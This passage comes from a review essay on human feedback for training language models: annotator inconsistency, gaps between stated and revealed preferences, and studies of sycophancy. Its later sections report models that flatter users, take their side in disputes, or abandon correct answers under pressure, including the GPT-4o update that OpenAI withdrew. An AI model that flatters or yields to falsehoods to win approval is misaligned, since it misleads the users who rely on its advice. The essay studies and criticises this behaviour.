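This formula does not measure whether people repeat their answers. If one annotator rates all five requests about child safety at 100, and another rates them 40, 60, 70, 85 and 100 according to how bad each one seems, the second may well get a higher inconsistency score, even if they would give the same ratings next week. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for people who use only part of the scale, but not for people who give every request in a theme the top rating.

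So it isn't surprising that people with low inconsistency scores gave harsher ratings, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness. Annotators who treat a whole theme as harmful may also look more consistent than those who judge each request separately.

To see how this affects verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing from only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published figure of 18.7% seems to combine the two, since together they make 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent half alone flipped about 11%. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, but Ghafouri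 and colleagues don't report how many. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

### Inattention and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content in ways that carelessness alone would not explain. Clearer instructions and better screening might therefore not fix most of it. The researchers also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not simply recruit a more consistent group of people.

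The attention checks are the weak point in this reply. PPC Land reports that Jenke and King found pass rates from about 30% to nearly 100%, depending on the check. People who said they were very preoccupied before a survey were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answers than people who weren't. An annotator can pass a check and still skim the next two responses. The difference between skimming and not caring about greetings matters to a developer because more time might help with the first but would do little about the second.

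Another objection is that random errors cancel out when developers pool many judgments, and often they do. If five annotators share a preference and each misreports it 20% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging can't remove errors that lean in one direction. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators firmly prefer response A, while the other 70 have no opinion but choose the longer response, B, three times in four. B wins by about 53 votes to 47, and adding more annotators only makes that result more certain.

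The logic is sound, but the evidence that real errors lean this way is mixed. The link between inconsistency and permissive ratings may come from how the paper measures inconsistency. The reactor requests are a better example, if they really are equivalent, because the 15-point gap remained after averaging across 91 people.

Developers could also use more elaborate statistical models that give each annotator a separate error rate, but Ghafouri and colleagues think these would group together responses that need different remedies. A developer who knows only that a model treats an annotator as 30% noisy can't tell whether to replace the annotator, rewrite the question or drop the item.

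Repeating questions need not cost much. In an example from the paper, a developer pays $5,000 for 10,000 annotations, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to estimate agreement across a whole dataset, but not to judge individuals precisely. Someone whose true rate of agreement is 68% could easily give the same answer on anywhere from 10 to 17 of 20 repeats.

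*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers base annotators' pay on how often they agree with themselves. This would save the cost of expert checkers, but it would also reward annotators who follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response, over those who reconsider a close call each time they see it.

### Different people, opposite orders

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of whether AI judges contradict themselves, and gave part of it to 20 graduate students for comparison. Each question had six answers, which the students compared in pairs. In the easy version the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from one model. When the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, the students' verdict changed for 14.5% of easy pairs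 and 33.2% of hard ones.

Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent, but they gave the two orders to different students so that nobody could answer from memory. Two students with firm but opposite preferences would therefore count as inconsistent. So would two students who agreed on which answer was better, if one of them thought the gap was small enough to call a tie.

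The figures still give a rough lower bound on self-agreement. If people's errors are independent, they can't on average agree with one another more often than with themselves, because whatever makes a person's answers inconsistent also makes them harder for others to match. So the students would probably have agreed with themselves at least 85% of the time on easy pairs and at least 67% on hard ones. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' view that the usual assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is plainly better. It also suggests that the 68% in the memory study may be typical of close comparisons.

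SAGE also counts how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of all six answers. Out of 30 verdicts per question, an average of 2.2 would have to change in the easy sets and 6.5 in the hard ones. Disagreements between the two orders account for 2.2 and 5.0 of these changes, so circular preferences added almost nothing in the easy sets and about 1.5 changes in the hard ones.

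### Two years later

In 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, two years after they had first rated responses. Each person talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same training but also learned a separate profile for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but was given a written description of the person.

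The study shows how well people agreed with themselves within one sitting. It does not measure test–retest agreement over two years, because nobody judged their old responses again. After each set of conversations, participants both ranked the four models and rated them from 0 to 100. They ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.57, so ratings and rankings put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order. People were judging the same conversations a few moments apart, so the mismatches can't come from different responses or from changes of mind over months. Some may come from the change of method, as in the experiments that compared ratings with choices.

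People's stated preferences seem to have lasted better. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of a good AI model they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than asking people to describe a good model from scratch. In the choice blindness experiments, most people accepted and even defended choices they had never made, so it's not surprising that people would endorse their own words. Almost half edited their descriptions when given the option, though usually not by much.

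The old ratings were still useful for training. On the 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on everyone's pooled data 4.3 points above the ordinary model, and the model with personal profiles 5.8 points above it, so the profiles added only about 1.5 points. When people ranked the models after talking with them, there was no reliable difference between the pooled and personal models.

This gain may be small because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, which leaves little to personalize. Kirk and colleagues lean towards this explanation, but also suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to the returning participants' topics and style. Noise could produce the same result. PRISM has about 45 ratings per person. If many of them depended on the other responses on the screen or on a passing mood, pooling 1,500 people would average out most of that noise, while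 a profile built from one person's ratings would keep much of it. If the returning participants had also rescored some of the responses they rated in 2023, the researchers could have estimated how much of each profile was noise.

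## Comparing what people say they want with what they reward

Many chatbots let users describe the kind of answers they want. Using these descriptions seems easier than inferring someone's tastes from a few dozen noisy ratings, but it works only if what people reward matches what they say they want, and often the match is poor. When Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, they found that the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for choosing a response. This may mean that people don't know what they want, but a weak correlation can have other causes, including how researchers measure what people say they care about.

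### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, linked the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants to their ratings of 29,347 responses. Participants rated seven attributes on sliders and called almost all of them important. The average was 90 out of 100 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, though only 54 for reflecting their own values. The researchers therefore looked mainly at which attributes each person rated above or below their own average.

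To find out what people rewarded, the researchers compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt. A generous rater or an easy question raises all the scores in a conversation together, so neither can affect the comparison. The researchers measured 12 features of each response and estimated a weight for each feature:

rating = level for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model + effect of screen position + error

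They designed seven of the features to match the attributes in the survey. The other five were things the survey never mentioned. Some of the weights were:

| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation | Matching survey item |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
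| Coherence | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | Safety |

Other things being equal, people rated a response about 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale than another if it was longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt. Length had a larger weight than anything else the researchers measured.

Kirk and colleagues set PRISM's 50-word limit partly to stop length from swaying people. It kept responses short, with a median of 57 words in Chen and colleagues' sample, but people still favored the longer ones. At this length, a longer response may contain a second useful sentence instead of padding, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer 800 words to 400.

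Length may also be a proxy for something people did ask for. Participants tended to see longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They may have been rewarding responses that really were more informative, as they had said they wanted, or responses that only seemed so because they were longer. Nobody independently checked the responses for accuracy, so the data can't distinguish between the two.

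### Capital letters and factuality

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people gave more weight to the attributes they had called important. They let the weight on each feature vary from person to person:

weight for this person = average weight + γ × this person's priority for the attribute

If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. It averaged 0.09 rating points across the seven attributes (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). By this test, people's stated priorities barely predicted what they rewarded.

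However, the features were crude. To measure factuality, the program counted numbers and capitalized words, so a response full of wrong dates would score very high. To measure safety, it counted phrases that expressed caution. Neither count had much to do with how factual or safe participants thought a response was, so someone who cared about facts had no particular reason to prefer responses with a high factuality score.

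Chen and colleagues also tried a measure based on people's perceptions. After each conversation, PRISM participants had rated how well their favorite response did on each attribute. The researchers averaged these ratings for each of the 21 models to get a profile of how factual, creative or safe people found it. They built the profiles from one half of the participants and tested them on the other. With this measure, γ averaged 0.93. People who put factuality high on their list did give higher ratings to models that other people found factual.

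When the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the original result didn't arise just because some models are better at everything.

Part of the gap between what people say and what they reward therefore comes from how each is measured, but it is hard to say how much. A profile averages the views of many people, so it is less noisy than a count of capital letters and might predict ratings better for that reason alone. The profiles also came only from responses that people had chosen, and they were very similar to each other. A model that people found factual was usually one they found helpful too. A third measure, which combined all 12 text features to best predict people's perceptions, fell between the other two, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from either.

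Even with the better measure, priorities had a small effect. A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and a difference of about one point rarely changes which response wins.

### Asking for shorter answers

The survey didn't cover answer length, but some participants brought it up in written comments after their conversations. Using word-matching rules, Chen and colleagues found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found.

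These comments predicted ratings. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it. The link was weaker but still held when they used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities people gave the seven attributes on the sliders did not predict how they weighed length.

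A request for shorter answers is much more concrete than a slider for "helpful." Participants also made these requests just after reading several answers, but set the sliders before seeing any. Either difference could explain why the comments worked better. PRISM participants may have learned that length mattered to them by reading answers, as Szymanski and colleagues' dietitians learned that clear writing mattered to them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people about length before they read anything.

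Participants differed a good deal in how they weighed length. If their weights follow a bell curve, the researchers' estimates imply that about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. But PRISM has too little data on each person to show which people these are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights twice, once from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

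The researchers also tried to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher in a new conversation. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, was right 65.8% of the time. They then changed what it knew:

| Change | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|
| Add the person's stated priorities | −0.23 to +0.02, depending on the method |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
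| Add the person's comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Learning more about people in general helped far more than learning about the individual, which fits the small gain from personal profiles in PRISM-X. This is partly because there were only about six conversations per person. An average over everyone could also hide a much larger gain for the few people who had made a clear request.

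### Choosing lotteries and describing the choice

PRISM gave participants no particular incentive to describe their preferences well, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) did. Ellis and Huang asked 267 Americans to pick one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. People could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. They then picked from 13 new pairs themselves. Each person's bonus depended on one lottery, picked either by them or by an agent, so bad instructions could cost them money.

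The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's instructions. They then checked how often each copy predicted the person's new choices:

| What the model knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
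| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices reliably did better than instructions, but by less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were informative. When one lottery in a pair is plainly better, nearly everyone picks it, so the choice reveals little about the person. The informative pairs were hard to choose between or tested for well-known quirks in how people handle risk.

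One of these quirks is preferring a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but also preferring a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so according to the standard economic theory of risk, the preference should stay the same. Among people who showed no quirks in their first set of choices, instructions predicted new choices about as well as past choices did. Each additional quirk lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and of predictions from past choices by 2.6. This may be because some tastes are harder to describe. Someone who always wants the highest average payment can say so in a sentence, but someone who loves certainty and doesn't much mind the difference between two low chances would have to notice this before explaining it.

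Ellis and Huang conclude that people mainly struggle to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence is that Claude's written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, which shows that words can carry the information. Claude's instructions were also much longer, at about 1,500 characters against 240 for people's. But Claude inferred its instructions from the choices, not from anything the person knew. A participant who wrote "go for the highest chance" might have had a subtler rule in mind and failed to express it, or might have believed that this was the rule. Claude's version would predict better in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. The result also depends on which model writes the instructions. GPT-5.4 was right 71% of the time when it followed its own instructions, no better than when it followed people's.

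People couldn't tell which method served them better. Ellis and Huang asked them to hand their decisions to either the agent given their choices or the one given their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so the problem was that their expectations were often wrong. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, so giving everyone the same method would leave many people with the less accurate agent, and so would letting them choose.

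### From lotteries to text

A lottery is a set of prizes and their odds. People's tastes in lotteries largely come down to how much risk they will accept, and two good questions can reveal a lot about that. Nearly everything about a person's taste in poems would still be unknown after two choices between them, and in PRISM even six conversations did not reveal how a person weighed something as simple as length. So developers shouldn't expect a couple of choices to replace a user's instructions about writing. Tastes in text may also be harder to describe, which would make instructions less useful, but some wishes are easy to state. A user who wants answers under 100 words can say so, and a model that had only seen that user's choices might take a long time to work it out.

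Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, ran a similar comparison with texts. They asked 60 readers how much they read, which genres they liked, why they read, and how much they cared about things like plot and original style. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of short extracts from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI-written fiction. The readers' tastes varied widely, and people who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more than chance. The researchers tried many ways of predicting a reader's choices, including these:

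| Information about the reader | Prediction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of the reader's choices | A small language model trained for that reader | 75.8% |
| 90 of the reader's choices | A simple statistical model | About 62% |
| A profile that an AI model wrote from 90 choices | OpenAI's o4-mini | 61.4% |
| Survey answers and demographics | OpenAI's o4-mini | 61.4% |

The reader's choices seemed far more useful than the survey at least partly because the 75.8% is inflated. The researchers tested each model on about ten choices at a time, checked its accuracy after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best round. With so few test choices, one lucky guess adds about ten percentage points. The simple statistical model did not have this advantage, and it did about as well with 90 choices as o4-mini did with the survey. Choices may still be more useful than the survey, but this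 study can't show by how much.

It is also unclear how much the survey helped o4-mini. Without information about any reader, it predicted which extract most readers would prefer about as well as the best trained model did. Some of its success at predicting individuals' preferences therefore probably came from its ability to predict what people generally like to read.

Chung and colleagues give three possible reasons why survey answers were of limited use. They may have asked the wrong questions, they may have had too few readers, or the answers may contradict what people choose. The questions do seem poorly suited to the task, since knowing that someone loves crime novels does little to predict which of two 150-word extracts they will like, especially if one is a poem about a river.

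### Explaining the gap

These studies suggest four explanations for why people's statements and choices come apart, and each implies a different remedy:

| Explanation | Example | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | A reader thinks accuracy decides their ratings, but confident wording does | Learning from choices, or showing people what they tend to choose |
| Mismatched measures | A reader rewards accuracy, but the researcher counts capital letters | Measuring the attribute as the reader understands it |
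| Context | A reader wants short answers at work and long ones for fun | Asking about the particular occasion |
| Difficulty with words | A reader knows good writing on sight but can't describe it | Offering examples to choose from |

Any of these problems could produce the same weak correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show which one is the cause. More than one may also apply to the same person.

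The clearest evidence that people misjudge their own preferences comes from *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI model help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, who had sent them, and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, people favored help with emails that took effort to answer, and urgency made no overall difference. But when asked what had mattered most, they ranked urgency first.

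Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion, because people gave urgency and effort almost equal ranks, averaging 2.06 and 2.18 out of 4. The practical difference was also modest. A rule based on what people said predicted 57.7% of their choices, and one based on how they had chosen predicted 61.3%. But the second rule was tested on the same choices that set its weights, and a model tested on new choices predicted 60.5%. As Lai and colleagues also suggest, people might have understood their own preferences but given the more respectable answer, since it sounds better to ask for help with a deadline than with avoiding hard work.

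Chen and colleagues' results suggest more self-knowledge. When PRISM participants said they chose a response because it was factual, they usually also rated it as factual, and their reasons for different attributes didn't all vary together. So people may know what they thought of an answer without knowing which features of the text made them think it. But the participants gave their reasons right after rating the response's qualities, so they may have been trying to stay consistent.

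Measures of what people say they want and what they reward can fail to match because people use the same word for different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the descriptions that all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote of how a model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, appearing in 49% of the descriptions, and no other wish appeared in even a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to cite trusted sources or expert consensus. Others wanted it to present every side and let them decide, and a few wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Any single measure of truthfulness would be wrong for some of these people, even if each of them rewarded exactly what they had asked for.

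Many descriptions also came with conditions. One participant wrote that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked," and others distinguished professional help from storytelling, a distinction that PRISM's instructions had suggested. Like Chloe, whose choice of poem depends on the occasion, these people have no good way to rate the general importance of creativity on a slider. Chen and colleagues found that ratings depended on context too. In conversations about controversial topics, people gave length 1.68 points more weight and penalized refusals and disclaimers by 1.18 points less.

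Dev's taste in poems is an example of a preference that is hard to put into words. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes much of what people want from AI as tacit, meaning that they know it intuitively but struggle to express it. People may also leave out preferences because they don't think of them. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveler could easily have asked to avoid long layovers but didn't think to.

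Short statements are weak evidence that people can't express themselves. PRISM participants wrote about 40 words on how a model should behave, in the middle of a longer survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these statements as top-of-mind answers and point out that people may not mention things they take for granted. This probably explains why only half of the participants asked for truthfulness, even though factuality scored 89 out of 100 on the sliders.

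Researchers could test whether people don't know their own preferences or just can't put them into words. An AI model would write several plausible descriptions of a person's preferences, only one of them based on that person's choices, and the person would try to pick out their own. People who only lack the words should recognize the right description, while people who are mistaken about their preferences should do no better than chance. The test needs several descriptions because the choice blindness experiments suggest that people might accept any single description they were given.

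All four explanations assume that the person already has a preference, which both the statement and the choice reflect. If people instead construct preferences as they answer, a slider may bring one set of considerations to mind and a pair of responses another, much as pricing and choosing did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. In that case, neither answer is a mistaken version of the other, and better measures or clearer instructions would remove only part of the gap between them.

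### Trusting statements and trusting choices

Most of these studies judged statements by how well they predicted choices or ratings, a standard by which a choice can never be wrong. If someone who tends to gamble too much told an AI agent to avoid risks, the instruction would be a mistake by Ellis and Huang's test. They acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes what the person says differ from what they choose.

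*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a party guest who keeps eating chips but would rather stop. A host who judges by behavior brings more chips. The paper treats the guest's long-run wish as the real preference and the impulse as an obstacle to it. This is a reasonable way to think about products that people regret using, though not everyone would accept it, since people also enjoy chips.

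Social media provides the strongest evidence for listening to what people say. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm had picked half of the tweets, mostly by predicting what each user would engage with, and the other half were the latest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have favored tweets that users already agreed with.

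*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 young adults who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When these participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. The study can't show how common this gap between statements and behavior is, because the researchers left out people without it. It is also easier to choose worthy reading for someone else, so the participants' choices may not show what they would pick for themselves.

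These results apply only partly to RLHF. Users in Milli and colleagues' study gave their opinions of specific tweets, much as an annotator does when comparing two responses. The evidence therefore counts more against learning from signals such as clicks or how long people keep chatting than against learning from deliberate ratings.

Deliberate choices have a different weakness. People may not know enough about what they are choosing. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) argues that choices stop revealing preferences when people find it laborious to process information about the options. Checking a chatbot's facts is often laborious. In 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. This evidence is only anecdotal, but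 these participants more likely missed the errors than wanted them. If so, a request for truthfulness is a better guide to their preferences than their ratings.

This works only if the user and the developer agree about what is true. Another participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. That person could sincerely ask for the truth and still be unhappy with an accurate answer.

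The case for relying on people's choices is strongest for qualities they can easily judge, such as tone or how well a poem reads. Choices also force people to make trade-offs that they can avoid in a survey. Someone who rates both helpfulness and safety at 90 hasn't said whether they prefer a direct answer or a careful one, but they have to decide when choosing between the two.

Developers may already be settling such conflicts without meaning to. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude's predictions based on people's choices differed from those based on their instructions on a quarter of the questions. When given both in these cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4 followed them in 49% of its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang link this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, though they did not test the idea. Neither model was told which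 people's instructions were a better guide than their choices.

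## Approval in the moment and judgement afterwards

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may enjoy hearing that they were right, then think worse of the answer once the friendship has ended. Annotators and users usually judge an answer within minutes, so their ratings can't reflect anything they learn later. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by looking at sycophancy, since agreement and flattery are pleasant to read but can make for bad advice.

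### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on advice about disputes. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged each author to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either defended the author or sided with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people who got the agreeable replies differed from those who got the disapproving ones:

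| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title added an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it swayed them about as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had seen a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen an agreeable one.

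In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is some evidence that the agreeable replies misled people. People's own disputes had no outside verdict. Some people may have been right, and a model told to disapprove would still have tried to change their minds. The 9% difference in quality ratings is also hard to interpret, because people may have marked down the model that condemned them rather than rewarded the one that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

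*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, well above the third expected by chance.

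People who chose the agreeable model were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So their choice may have accurately reflected what they wanted from the conversation, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as a judgement of the advice.

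### Three weeks of agreement

If people like agreeable answers only because they haven't yet seen the results, their approval should fade with experience. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning each to the agreeable, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model had 12 conversations about situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The agreeable model kept receiving higher ratings for helpfulness than the others, and its users felt increasingly understood by it.

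Yet they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral model, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers think the model made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs replication.

If the effect is real, users would have trouble noticing this downside even afterwards, because each person lived through only one version of those three weeks and couldn't know how satisfied they would have been with a different model. The researchers could see the difference only because they compared groups, and asking users for their opinion later would not have revealed it.

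### Preferring a little less

Other experiments suggest that people don't simply prefer whichever model agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. A second version was told to help people feel confident in that leaning, which raised the figure to 77%.

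People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice the researchers honored for a few participants. These differences are tiny, but none favors the more sycophantic version.

The standard chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic version, people with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments it gives.

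Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary model with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two instructed to be more sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version received lower average ratings than the ordinary model for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26), and participants also found it less respectful. But ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ reliably from those of the ordinary model.

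In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. The participants never saw this test, so the results don't show that people approve of models that give in to falsehoods. They were discussing questions of opinion, where an accuracy-first model can come across as argumentative without being any more correct. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not only its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. When another 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they were writing, an AI grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the final drafts.

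### Task, baseline and dose

These results look less contradictory when the comparisons are side by side:

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user | Approves of the user | People rate the approving one 9% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Agrees | 54.6% choose the agreeable one |
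| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary model | People prefer the ordinary one |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Extra sycophancy | No reliable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | Extra sycophancy | People slightly prefer the ordinary one |

People seem to dislike models that are less agreeable than usual, but gain little or nothing from models that are more so. Suppose that approval is highest at some level of agreement *s\** and falls with the square of the distance from it:

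approval = maximum − (s − s\*)²

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best level is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a disapproving model at 1 loses 25 points, a neutral one at 4 loses 4, an ordinary one at 6 loses nothing, and an exaggerated one at 7 loses 1. A curve of this shape would produce a clear preference for agreement in the first three rows of the table and almost none in the last two, because the ordinary models would already be near the top of the curve. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

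The tasks could also explain the difference. People who describe a painful conflict may want comfort, while people deciding how much to invest want to make the right decision. Conlon and Schwardmann varied both the task and the amount of agreement, but none of their tasks involved a painful conflict in the person's own life, so their results can't show whether people in that situation would welcome extra sycophancy.

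If the curve is right, reducing flattery would lower user ratings, but adding more and more of it wouldn't keep raising them. A developer who made an ordinary model better at sticking to correct answers might see its satisfaction scores fall, even though truthfulness is what people most often say they want.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

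The update combined several changes, including some meant to improve how the model used memory and more recent data, and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. It did not report how much each change contributed.

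Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of ChatGPT users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to release the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the company had just added to training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. If people like agreeable answers when they read them, a model that has learned to give such answers will also do well in a trial that uses these measures.

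OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

Neither account follows individual users over time, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. The people who objected may not be the ones who gave a thumbs-up. Users could also like each answer and dislike the model without contradicting themselves. For example, praise for a business plan is pleasant, but a model that praises every plan doesn't help a user choose between them. The user will notice this only after showing it a few plans, so a thumbs-up on one answer can't record it.

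### Feedback in hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when feedback comes after the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every feature of the products, but the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and said which of two chatbot conversations it preferred. In the usual RLHF setup, it gave its preference right after deciding whether to buy. In the hindsight setup, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the TV had the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

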